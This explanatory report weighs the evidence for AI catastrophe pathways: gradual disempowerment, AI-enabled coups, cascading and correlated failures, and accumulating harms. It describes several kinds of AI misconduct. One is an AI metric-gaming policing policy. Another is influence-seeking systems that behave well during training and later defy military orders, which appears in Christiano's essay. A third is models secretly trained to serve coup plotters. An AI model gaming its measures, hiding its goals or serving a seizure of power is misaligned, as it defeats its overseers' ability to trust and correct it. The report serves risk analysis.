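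Trial and error can show which messages persuade someone to vote for a candidate, because each attempt has a clear result. It is much worse at showing whether that candidate would help create the society the voter wants. Christiano expected machine learning to widen this gap.

Policing is one of his examples. As an invented illustration of how it could go wrong, suppose a city has 10,000 crimes a year and victims report half of them. If the police prevent a tenth of the crimes, reports fall from 5,000 to 4,500. If they instead make reporting so tedious that only 40% of victims do it, reports fall to 4,000, although crime hasn't fallen. An AI system that tries many policies and keeps whichever produces the fewest reports would choose to make reporting tedious.

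People would notice problems like this at first and choose better measures. Christiano argued that society would eventually become too complex for people to work out how to repair it. They would then need AI for the repairs as well, and that AI would also pursue something measurable. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, because they really would be getting richer for a while. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

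In the second half of the essay, some AI systems seek influence for themselves. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that sought influence would have good reason to perform well. Such systems might behave well until a war or disaster left people unable to recover if many automated systems failed at once. Military leaders might then find that their orders were not carried out. Christiano later clarified in the comments that "influence" included control of the military. He did not know how often training would produce such systems, but people could slowly lose their influence even if it never did.

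### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, developed the slow version into a general argument about institutions. It has six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also simply by being necessary to them.
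3. If AI replaces human work and thinking, people will lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect each other, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough from what people want, people will lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps permanently.

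People have influence partly because institutions need them, which is easy to overlook because it has been true in every society. In the United States, workers' pay has been about 60% of economic output for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. People therefore do much of the work and, through their spending, decide much of what the economy produces. If AI did the work, most people would lose their main source of money to spend.

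Companies would have strong reasons to replace people with AI. They can copy an AI system in moments and don't have to pay it a minimum wage, while a person takes years to train. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop investing in skills before AI has mastered them. A student who expects AI to take over translation has little reason to spend five years learning to translate, and an employer has little reason to pay for the training. With fewer good translators, companies would need the AI more.

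Wages might rise for much of this time. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it can do all of them. For example, a surveyor whose AI writes the reports can inspect more buildings in a day, and so is worth more to an employer until the AI can inspect buildings too.

The argument about culture is similar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, and a movement that ruins its followers tends to lose them, which has limited how harmful ideas could become. AI systems could keep such a movement going without human followers. They could also test new slogans and conspiracy theories much faster than people learn to resist them.

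Kulveit and colleagues give one example of a cultural pattern that AI helped spread. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody and occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people did most of the spreading, so the example is weak evidence that AI could sustain a dangerous ideology by itself.

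The argument about states has better historical support. Governments that rely on oil revenue often depend less on their citizens, and can use the money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues think that revenue from AI could have the same effect. Even a totalitarian state needs human police, who can refuse orders or let the government fall. AI could replace many of them and help the state predict and stop protests. If AI also drafted and interpreted the laws, people might find them too complicated to use against the state.

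Taxing AI companies to give everyone an income could make up for lost wages, but it could also leave citizens dependent on a government that no longer needs their taxes. For example, a citizen who used to pay £10,000 a year in tax might instead receive £20,000 a year from the government. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a remedy like this moves the problem from the economy to the state, which is under its own pressure to rely on AI.

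### Richer but less powerful

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but control a shrinking share of the world's resources, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

Suppose an economy produces £100 billion a year and people receive 90% of the income. AI then raises output to £1,000 billion, but people's share falls to 20%. Their income more than doubles, from £90 billion to £200 billion, but they now decide how to spend only 20% of the total, down from 90%. This is relative disempowerment, and most people might be pleased with it.

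Now suppose they used to spend half of their £90 billion on food, housing and energy, and AI companies' demand for land and power makes these ten times as expensive. The same necessities would cost £450 billion, more than twice what everyone earns. People would be absolutely disempowered even though the economy was booming. But this would happen only if land and energy stayed very scarce, and an economy that can grow tenfold could presumably build many more power stations.

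Absolute disempowerment could clearly become a catastrophe, because people would die. Relative disempowerment would be one only if people could never regain control. Kulveit and colleagues expect it could become irreversible, but this is hard to establish in advance, and a population that was still rich and voted would have some means of changing course.

### How many people a coup needs

The faster threat model comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They argue that people who want to seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this obstacle. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

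Suppose a plot needs 50 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing in a way that ruins it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, that chance rises to about 77%. Real plotters choose people they trust, and one refusal can encourage others, so these figures are only illustrative.

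Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways this could happen. A head of state might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal only to the head of state. Someone at an AI company might secretly train a model to serve them, then wait for the army to adopt it. Or a few people might have sole use of an AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

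AI could also make coups harder. If developers trained a military model to refuse illegal orders, and the training worked, every copy would refuse. Coup leaders can pressure soldiers by threatening their families, but they would not have that leverage over a model. Whether AI makes coups easier or harder therefore depends largely on who controls the training and whether anyone else can inspect the result.

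A coup of this kind does not require an AI that wants power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that AI becomes especially dangerous when a system combines great ability at work that brings power, such as research or persuasion, with skill at planning and an understanding of how to gain and keep power. But a person could supply the planning and the understanding. With Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, people chose the target, gathered the intelligence and coordinated the attack. People also made the main decisions in the 2025 spying campaign that used Claude Code.

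Relying on a human planner has disadvantages for the plotters. One person can direct only so many systems, and investigators may find the instructions. A human planner also helps only if the AI can do the rest of the work well enough, and today's models couldn't replace an army even with a brilliant strategist directing them.

### What AI would have to be able to do

Like gradual disempowerment, an AI-enabled coup meets this report's criteria only if we extrapolate from current trends, because both need abilities that AI has not yet shown in any test. A coup might become possible sooner, though, because it requires AI to replace soldiers, police and officials but not farmers or nurses. However, the plotters would need the AI to work the first time, while a company can keep trying until automation is profitable.

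People could keep a lot of influence even if AI lacked only a few abilities. Suppose that running an electricity grid takes 100 kinds of work and AI can do 95 of them. The people who do the other five can still cut off the electricity by going on strike. They may even have more leverage than before, because there are fewer of them to organise and each is harder to replace. They would lose that leverage when AI learned the last few jobs. Human influence could therefore last until late in the process of automation and then disappear quickly, much as wages do in Kulveit and colleagues' model.

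### Call centres and young workers

Call centres are a good place to look for early signs, since much of the work is conversation. *Where will call center workers go* puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 when a person handles it and a few cents when an AI agent does.

Employment in call centres has started to fall. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) estimates that it is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Revelio, a workforce data company, has figures for 70 quarters since 2009, and employment was lower than a year earlier only in the last eight. The most recent fall was the steepest.

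The decline in call centre employment began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, but the timing alone does not prove that chatbots caused it. A comparison within middle-income countries is more informative. Before ChatGPT, call centre employment there rose and fell with other office work. Afterwards it stalled or declined while other office work kept growing. Only 10.8% of the call centre workers who moved to other jobs got better-paid ones in technical support, customer success, or software and data. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

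The Philippines, one of the largest suppliers of call centre work, seems to contradict this. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the country's contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of almost 4%. Ayeng (2026), in *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, cites the industry association's total of 1.68 million full-time employees.

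Both sets of figures could be right. The Philippine total includes other business services, and work may have moved there from richer countries even as the world total fell. AI might be helping that work to move. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that companies can trade labour between countries more easily when language is less of a barrier.

AI can also help call centre workers without replacing them. In one study described by The Straits Times, AI assistance let customer support workers resolve 15% more problems an hour, with the largest gains for the least experienced. A company could then handle the same number of problems with 13% fewer workers, but it would need as many as before if cheaper service attracted 15% more work.

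The main reason call centres haven't automated more of their work is that the technology isn't good enough yet, according to *Where will call center workers go*. Some companies dismissed their staff but soon hired people again. Even in a job that seems well suited to chatbots, AI's ability to replace most workers still seems to be a projection from current trends rather than a measured result.

The American economy as a whole shows little sign that AI is displacing workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a Stanford study revised in August 2026, uses payroll records for millions of workers and finds no evidence of widespread job losses. But it finds a growing gap among workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment among young workers in less exposed jobs. The study finds no such gap among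 experienced workers.

Economists disagree about whether AI is responsible. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes research by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better. Torsten Slok of Apollo, an investment firm, blames a job market in which companies are neither hiring nor firing much. Erik Brynjolfsson, who leads the Stanford research, told Fortune that whatever the effect is, "it's not going away". Interest rates that began rising in 2022 could explain why the gap opened, but it is less obvious why they would still be widening it four years later, and only for young workers.

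Weak hiring of young people roughly matches what Kulveit and colleagues predict will happen when employers stop investing in human skills. It may matter more later, because today's trainees would be the experienced workers of the 2040s. The Straits Times suggests paid apprenticeships so that people can still learn a job after AI has taken over its simplest tasks.

None of these figures directly measures influence. Employment could fall by 5% while workers kept all their political power, or stay the same while managers let AI make the important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as the share of output that goes to AI systems and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Without such measures, we can easily overestimate or underestimate people's loss of influence from labour data.

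### Would people let it happen?

Gradual disempowerment sounds implausible partly because so many people would have reason to resist it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes this criticism of Kulveit and colleagues and of Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms. He argues that the feedback loops they describe only make things worse, and that both accounts treat people almost as onlookers.

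Jedlička's main historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. People are already resisting AI through strikes, hunger strikes and attempts to corrupt its training data. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes one global slide into disempowerment less likely.

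People can also react to AI before it has done much. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will fail and withdraw their money. In the same way, Jedlička argues, whether the public blames AI for a company's layoffs may matter more than whether AI caused them. He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which reactions to expected AI become strong enough to redirect its development.

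Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to fail. They argue that competitors will displace anyone who refuses to use AI, and that automated security forces could stop protests early. Christiano also expected popular movements for reform, though he thought most would be badly aimed. So the disagreement is more about whether resistance will work than whether people will resist.

Whether people can resist losing their influence probably depends on when they try. American screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in 2023 by going on strike, which put pressure on the studios because they still needed writers. A strike by people whose work nobody needs would achieve very little. If people keep their influence until late in the process, resistance could work for many years, but they would have to act while wages were still good and the danger still looked distant.

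Jedlička concedes that the Luddites' direct effect was short-lived and that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in charge. He also thinks that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupts them. The conflict he predicts would not necessarily be good, since it could turn violent.

The researcher Carl Shulman raised a different objection in 2019, in the comments on Christiano's essay. He thought a half-controlled world would be unstable. If AI systems still mostly did what people wanted, people would use those systems to fix the problems, and if people had already lost the power to do that, they would soon lose almost everything else. Christiano agreed that the slow stage could be short, perhaps only about a year. He also said he expected people to avoid catastrophe in the median case. A stage that short would hardly be gradual and would leave very little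 time for strikes or elections to change anything.

### Owners, voters and courts

People could also keep control of AI without working if they own it. Someone who lives on dividends may have plenty of influence without a job. Christiano answered that investors might own more and more on paper while AI advisers misled them about how their money was being used. That requires the advisers to be persuasive and badly aligned. A simpler problem is that many people own very little. If wages disappeared, they would depend on the owners' generosity or on the state.

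Pensioners are a powerful group of voters in most democracies, even though few of them have jobs. But the state that pays their pensions still relies on other people's taxes and labour, and many of those people have elderly parents or expect to retire themselves. Pensioners show that people can keep their influence after they stop working, but not that a whole population could do so at once.

Norway has had large oil revenues since the 1970s and is still a stable democracy, so a government with a large income besides taxes doesn't have to neglect its citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegian workers, soldiers and taxpayers. The example suggests that strong institutions help, and that countries would be better off having them before AI revenue arrives.

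Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make the law harder for people to understand, but AI could just as easily help them use it. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer could ask a chatbot to explain an eviction notice and draft a reply. This help would protect the tenant only if judges and officials still had some reason to enforce the law against powerful opponents.

Kulveit responded to objections of this kind in a follow-up essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025). He complained that people tend to move the hard part of the problem to whichever institution they aren't discussing. For example, someone worried about jobs may rely on the government to redistribute income without asking why it would still want to. This is a fair reply to anyone who relies on a single safeguard, but less convincing against the view that ownership, votes and courts could all weaken somewhat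 and still be enough together.

### Deciding to hand over power

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies publicly debated whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do this, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

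Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will and said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Axios stood by its report. The dispute is a small example of the public reaction Jedlička expects, since the superintelligent AI in question does not yet exist.

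Amodei also distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. The distinction is clear for a car, but less so for a government office. A benefits office might first use AI to collect evidence about each claim, then to recommend a decision, and later to draft the rules for deciding. Each of these is a task, and no official would have to choose to let AI govern. But if the staff no longer understood the rules well enough to change them, the AI would in practice be deciding who gets benefits.

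## How separate harms spread, add up or are contained

A benefits office whose staff can no longer change its rules, a hacked hospital, or a chatbot that gives thousands of people bad advice can do serious harm without causing a catastrophe. Such harms would have to grow a great deal before they killed millions of people or permanently ended human control. One failure can cause others, in a cascade. Small harms can also accumulate, each weakening a society a little, until it can't withstand a shock it would once have survived. Even then, people might recover, in which case the loss wouldn't be permanent.

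Whether a cascade dies out depends on how many further failures each failure causes. Suppose each company that fails brings down R others on average. If R is below 1, one failure leads to about 1/(1 − R) failures in total, including the first. The total is two when R is 0.5, five when it is 0.8 and 20 when it is 0.95. If R is 1 or more, the cascade may continue until somebody stops it or few vulnerable companies remain. A modest increase in how much companies depend on each other can therefore make a cascade much larger.

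### Complex interaction and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that meet two conditions.

Complex interaction means that parts of a system affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A control room light suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

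The other condition is tight coupling. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly leads to the next, with little room to pause, improvise or use a substitute. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a lecturer who falls ill can give the lecture next week. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow thought that nuclear power stations were both complex and tightly coupled, and that extra safety devices could make them more dangerous by adding parts that interact.

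Other researchers disagreed that accidents are inevitable under these conditions. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and found organisations that ran complex, tightly coupled systems for years with very few serious accidents. Perrow's theory also doesn't predict how bad an accident will be, and Three Mile Island killed nobody directly. Complexity and tight coupling are a good reason to look for cascades, but they don't show that one will happen or be large.

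AI agents could strengthen both conditions. They leave people less time to notice a mistake. When agents from different companies react to each other's prices and messages, they may also produce behaviour that no one designed. But AI could also make a system easier to understand, for example by working out from hundreds of readings that a valve is stuck.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write that a cascade can damage the means of stopping it. If a power cut disables the phone network, repair crews can't coordinate, and the power stays off for longer. They cite a 2010 model by Buldyrev and colleagues, in which two interdependent networks are more fragile than either would be alone. But they warn that a model like this applies to a real power grid only if there is evidence of which parts depend on which. Feedback can also limit the damage, as when a response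 calms a disturbance.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

On May 6, 2010, US share prices fell sharply and then mostly recovered in just over half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close.

In a joint investigation published that September, American regulators found that an investment company had started an automated sale of 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on a day when investors were already nervous. The company had set its program to target 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price.

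This rule was dangerous because high volume doesn't always mean that many people want to buy. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. In one period of 14 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. For example, at 10,000 contracts a minute, the program would sell 900. If traders tripled the volume by passing the same contracts around, it would sell 2,700, even if no new investors wanted to buy them.

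The fall spread from futures to individual shares as many automated traders stopped trading. With hardly any buyers left, a few shares briefly sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

An automatic safeguard paused trading in the futures for five seconds. In Perrow's terms, this loosened the coupling just long enough for some of the pressure to sell to ease and for buyers to return. Prices then began to rise, and by about 3 p.m., less than half an hour after the sale began, most shares were again trading close to sensible prices. Regulators later limited how far a single share's price can move within a few minutes.

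The cause of the crash is still not fully settled. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and argued that he had contributed to the crash. Researchers disagree about how much difference he made.

### The CrowdStrike failure of 2024

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers. The update made CrowdStrike's program look for a 21st item of data where there were only 20, which crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services.

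The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 began as a correlated failure, since every machine crashed for the same reason, and then cascaded within the affected organisations. At Delta Air Lines, a system that matched crews to flights fell so far behind that the airline cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

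CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the machines that had already crashed couldn't stay on long enough to download a correction. Technicians often had to restart them one at a time and delete the faulty file by hand. If each machine took 15 minutes, repairing all 8.5 million would take about 2.1 million hours, or a year's work for more than 1,000 people. Many technicians worked at once, and CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of its Windows installations were running again after six days, and about 99% after ten.

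Neither failure needed advanced AI, so both are useful evidence about how known capabilities could cause a catastrophe. Both also ended quickly, partly because many other systems still worked. Investors outside the falling market had money to buy shares, and technicians could look up instructions on working phones and other computers.

### What financial authorities expect from AI

A failure can spread further through fear than through technical connections. In 2021, criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to much of the eastern United States, and the company shut down the pipeline. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and petrol stations ran out. The Federal Reserve (2022) used this case to explain how a cyberattack on one bank might lead customers to withdraw money from banks that nobody had attacked.

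The European Central Bank's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) includes a paper on AI in finance. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the paper found that financial firms could face the same risks even if they used AI for different tasks. For example, if a bank used a provider's model to decide who gets a loan and an investment fund used the same model to research shares, an outage would stop both. The paper recommends better data on how companies use AI and stronger oversight of critical providers.

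Banks and other financial firms have quickly come to depend on fewer suppliers for AI models. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) cites a 2024 speech by Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England, who said that three companies supplied 44% of the outside AI models used by British financial firms, up from 18% in 2022. If the largest of the three supplied half of that 44%, a fault in its models could affect more than a fifth of the outside models in use.

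Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, gave a broader warning in an August 2026 letter to the G20 finance ministers. He wrote as chair of the Financial Stability Board (2026), an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, and considered cyberattacks the most immediate danger from the latest AI models. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) quotes his advice to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies".

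Bailey also wanted firms to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", meaning on machines with nothing installed. That ability would matter in a scenario Martin describes from Britain's National Risk Register, in which attackers overwrite the data on financial companies' hard drives. Restoring the systems could take years. Customers who no longer trusted the balances in their accounts might also withdraw their money all at once.

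That is a worst case for planners, not a forecast. Martin reported in September that nobody had yet seen attackers widely exploit the newly disclosed flaws. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the European Union's financial system, expects AI to favour attackers in the short to medium term but eventually strengthen defences, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026).

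AI is only one of the problems that worry these officials. In April, the Financial Stability Board warned that several weaknesses could cause trouble at the same time, and its main concern then was the war in the Middle East. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) summarises the longer list in Bailey's August letter, which includes fragile government bond markets, heavily indebted investors and AI companies' high share prices. AI companies and cloud providers also invest in each other, so losses at one could spread to the rest. A bank that could survive a cyberattack or a market crash on its own might fail if both happened in the same week.

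### Separate suppliers with the same weakness

Companies often protect themselves by using more than one supplier. The University of St.Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) announces a report, written with Zurich Insurance Group, that questions how well this works for AI. The report distinguishes concentration risk, where organisations depend on the same provider, from correlation risk, where separate systems fail or respond in similar ways.

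Concentration can be hard to see. Suppose a hospital uses two AI suppliers, and each breaks down on one day in 1,000 through its own faults. If those faults are independent, both suppliers will be down on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But if both run on one cloud service that fails on one day in 2,000, the hospital will lose both about once every five and a half years. A hospital that didn't know its suppliers shared a cloud service could underestimate the risk of losing both by a factor of several hundred.

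Correlation risk can exist even when every system is running normally. Two banks could use different models that both underestimate the risk of the same kind of loan, and neither bank would see an error message. Studies of how much models' mistakes overlap suggest that this is realistic. Insurers are particularly exposed because they rely on most customers having a good year when a few have a bad one, and a weakness that affects every customer would bring all the claims at once.

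The report doesn't estimate how often this will happen or what it would cost. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) says the report draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. As an insurer, Zurich has good reason to study connected losses, but it may also benefit when customers worry about them. The report is better evidence that companies overlook shared dependencies than that a large failure is likely.

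AI agents can also cause trouble by competing, even when none of them fails. In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara and colleagues simulated four settings in which people shared limited resources. The group did worse when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. This might happen if, say, 1,000 agents each reserved three doctor's appointments so that their users could choose the best one later. Other patients would then find none free, even though there might be enough for everybody.

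A single agent could avoid that waste by coordinating everyone's requests, but its failures and mistakes would affect everyone. Reducing the harm from competition can therefore increase the harm from correlated failure. The results come from simulations, so they don't show how large either effect would be in a real health service.

### How small harms could accumulate

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) that people pay too much attention to sudden disasters. The usual view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, is that an existential catastrophe would come from one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that many smaller harms from AI could weaken societies until some event pushes them into a collapse from which they can't recover.

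She illustrates it with a "perfect storm" scenario, which runs roughly as follows:

1. AI-generated falsehoods and targeted manipulation make it harder for people to agree on basic facts.
2. Attackers use AI to exploit the growing number of connected devices, so everyday systems become less secure.
3. Governments and companies use AI to watch people more closely, and trust in institutions falls.
4. Automation costs people their jobs and increases inequality.
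5. Automated decisions violate people's rights, which adds to the anger and division.
6. A large attack then disables power supplies, and weakened societies can't contain the disorder and conflict that follow.

The harms before the attack are not existential by themselves, and most involve things that AI can already do to some extent. They matter in the scenario because they affect each other. For example, people who no longer believe their government may ignore emergency instructions during a blackout.

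Accumulated harms can raise the risk of collapse even if shocks never get bigger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country can withstand any shock smaller than 100 units, and that larger ones come once in 200 years on average. The chance of a shock it can't withstand in the next 30 years is then about 14%. If years of smaller harms reduce its limit to 60 units, and shocks above that level come once in 20 years on average, the chance rises to about 79%.

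Nobody has measured such a limit for a real country, so it is hard to know whether any country is close to one. Societies also repair themselves. A wave of fraud, for example, may lead banks to improve their checks. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis requires damage to build up faster than people repair it, over many years and in several parts of society at once. AI's contribution is also hard to separate from other causes, since political trust was falling in many countries long before chatbots existed.

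If the scenario's final attack is big enough to destroy a healthy society, the earlier harms added little. If a healthy society would recover from it within days, the scenario depends almost entirely on how much AI has weakened people's response, and there is very little evidence about that.

One way to look for accumulating harm is to measure how long recovery takes. Ecologists have found that lakes close to a sudden change recover more slowly from small disturbances. If hospitals took longer each year to recover from similar computer failures, that would be a warning sign. Counting failures would not reveal this, because hospitals could have fewer failures while getting worse at coping with them.

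Kasirzadeh's accumulative route overlaps with gradual disempowerment, but gradual disempowerment doesn't need a final shock.

### From disaster to permanent loss

Sienicki and Sienicki set a demanding standard for anyone who claims that AI could end humanity's future. A typical argument starts with a dangerous use or failure of AI. The argument must then show that:

1. the failure has serious effects in the real world;
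2. those effects spread on a large scale;
3. attempts to intervene fail;
4. the result is a catastrophe for civilisation;
5. people can't preserve or rebuild what they need; and
6. the loss is permanent.

Each step needs its own evidence. If each of the six steps had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the sequence would have a 1.6% chance of being completed once it had started. If each had a 90% chance, the figure would be 53%. A well-documented cyberattack may provide a lot of evidence about the early steps but almost none about the later ones, whose probabilities could greatly change the result. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that real events may skip steps or go through several at once.

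Claims about extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment each need different evidence. Extinction is especially hard to bring about, because people live in many scattered places and some depend very little on modern infrastructure. An attacker who destroyed every bank and power station would still need another way to kill the survivors. Evidence that a collapse lasted a long time doesn't show that it was irreversible. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people, and the population recovered, though it took well over a century.

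Sienicki and Sienicki also give a formula for the total risk of permanent loss. It multiplies the chance of a catastrophe by the chance that people then fail to avoid permanent loss, and adds the chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe. They don't estimate these chances, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose there is a 2% chance of catastrophe, a 95% chance of avoiding permanent loss after one, and a 0.5% chance of permanent loss through slow disempowerment without one. The total is then 0.1% + 0.5%, or 0.6%. If the chance of avoiding permanent loss after a catastrophe fell to 80%, the total would rise to 0.9%, even though catastrophe would be no more likely.

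Recovery also requires avoiding all three outcomes. If people had a 90% chance of avoiding each one after a catastrophe, their chance of avoiding all three would be between 70%, if no more than one of them could ever happen, and 90%, if the same chain of events caused all three.

People may find it hard to intervene even when they can switch off the AI. Turning off a model doesn't undo what it has already done, and if a hospital relies on it to manage drug supplies, switching it off may hurt patients. A dangerous process is also harder to stop when more copies of it are running. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that an off switch works best as part of a larger plan that specifies who has authority to use it and how essential services will continue.

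A society can keep its engineers, fuel and spare parts but lose the ability to bring them together. After a large failure, people need reliable communication and clear authority to decide who gets help first. If a cascade of failures disabled phones and payments, shortages could become serious while warehouses were still full.

### How far the evidence goes for each pathway

The known-capability pathways differ in how close they come to meeting this standard.

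| Pathway | Initiating harm | How it spreads | Main barrier | Worst outcome the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare faults | A popular model sometimes gives dangerous answers | Heavy use | User reports and quick repairs | Separate harm to many people |
| Cheap cyberattacks | More organisations suffer break-ins | Shared suppliers and unrepaired software | Repairs, backups and working by hand | Costly disruption of essential services |
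| Biological attack | Someone releases a pathogen with AI's help | Infection | Laboratory skill, materials and public health | Mass death if an attack succeeds, but AI has not been shown to get novices that far |
| Correlated failure | Many systems have the same flaw | A shared model, supplier or update | Independent backups and gradual releases | Days of disruption for millions of people |
| Delegated decisions | An agent takes a harmful action | Access to other systems | Limited access and human approval | Break-ins at real organisations |
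| Gradual disempowerment | Employers stop needing workers | Competition and lost bargaining power | Votes, ownership and strikes | Weaker hiring of young people in some jobs, with AI's role disputed |
| AI-enabled coup | A few people use AI to seize power | Control of automated forces | People who refuse and inspections of models | None so far, because it needs abilities no test has shown |

The last column covers only what today's evidence supports, so actual outcomes could be worse. No row extends to extinction or permanent loss of control, and each stops short at a different point.

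Past pandemics show that a disease can kill millions once it spreads from person to person. It is much less certain that AI would help someone make and release such a disease in a biological attack. If it did, the attack could become a catastrophe without any further help from AI.

Cyberattacks have already disrupted hospitals and fuel supplies, but there is much less evidence that attackers could keep essential services down for weeks in many places, despite repair crews and people working by hand.

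The largest gap in the argument for gradual disempowerment is between people losing some jobs and people losing control for good. The threat model already includes permanent loss of control, so no separate disaster is needed. But someone would still have to show why voters, owners and courts could never reverse that loss.

If a state delegates nuclear launch decisions to AI, a mistaken launch could kill millions without a long cascade of failures. The evidence so far, however, concerns AI agents in tests and offices.

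### When several shocks arrive together

So far, societies have absorbed every shock of the kinds in the table. The Flash Crash was over in less than an hour, and almost all the machines CrowdStrike had crashed were working again within ten days. In its November review, the European Central Bank found that banks had withstood past shocks well overall, partly because of reforms after the 2008 financial crisis, and that they still had plenty of capital and cash in reserve.

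Some of those shocks overlapped. The European Central Bank reports that the euro area's economy coped in 2026 with disrupted energy supplies, trade disputes and extreme weather. COVID-19 reached almost every country within months and killed millions of people, but power stations, food supplies and phone networks mostly kept working. People who expect societies to cope with AI can fairly cite both as evidence.

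These examples also show that recovery depends heavily on reserves. Europe's energy supplies held up partly because countries used stored oil, and the bank warns that this protection will fade. Optimism about AI also helped by encouraging investment and growth. If AI disappointed investors while energy was still expensive, that support could disappear when it was most needed.

Recovery usually depends on help from places that haven't failed. In April 2025, a cascading failure that lasted only seconds cut off electricity across mainland Spain and Portugal. Engineers restored almost all of it by the next morning, partly with power from France and Morocco. If the French and Moroccan grids had failed at the same time, restoring power would probably have taken much longer.

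The number of repair specialists creates a similar limit. Suppose a country has enough of them to rebuild the computer systems of 20 large companies a month, and each company can survive for three months without its systems. If attackers hit 20 companies, all of them will recover, but if they hit 200, the specialists can save only 60 in time and the other 140 will fail.

AI could make simultaneous failures more likely, because many organisations use the same models and an attacker can use cheap agents against thousands of targets at once. A single correction can sometimes fix a shared flaw for everyone, but it would help much less after attackers had erased different data from each victim.

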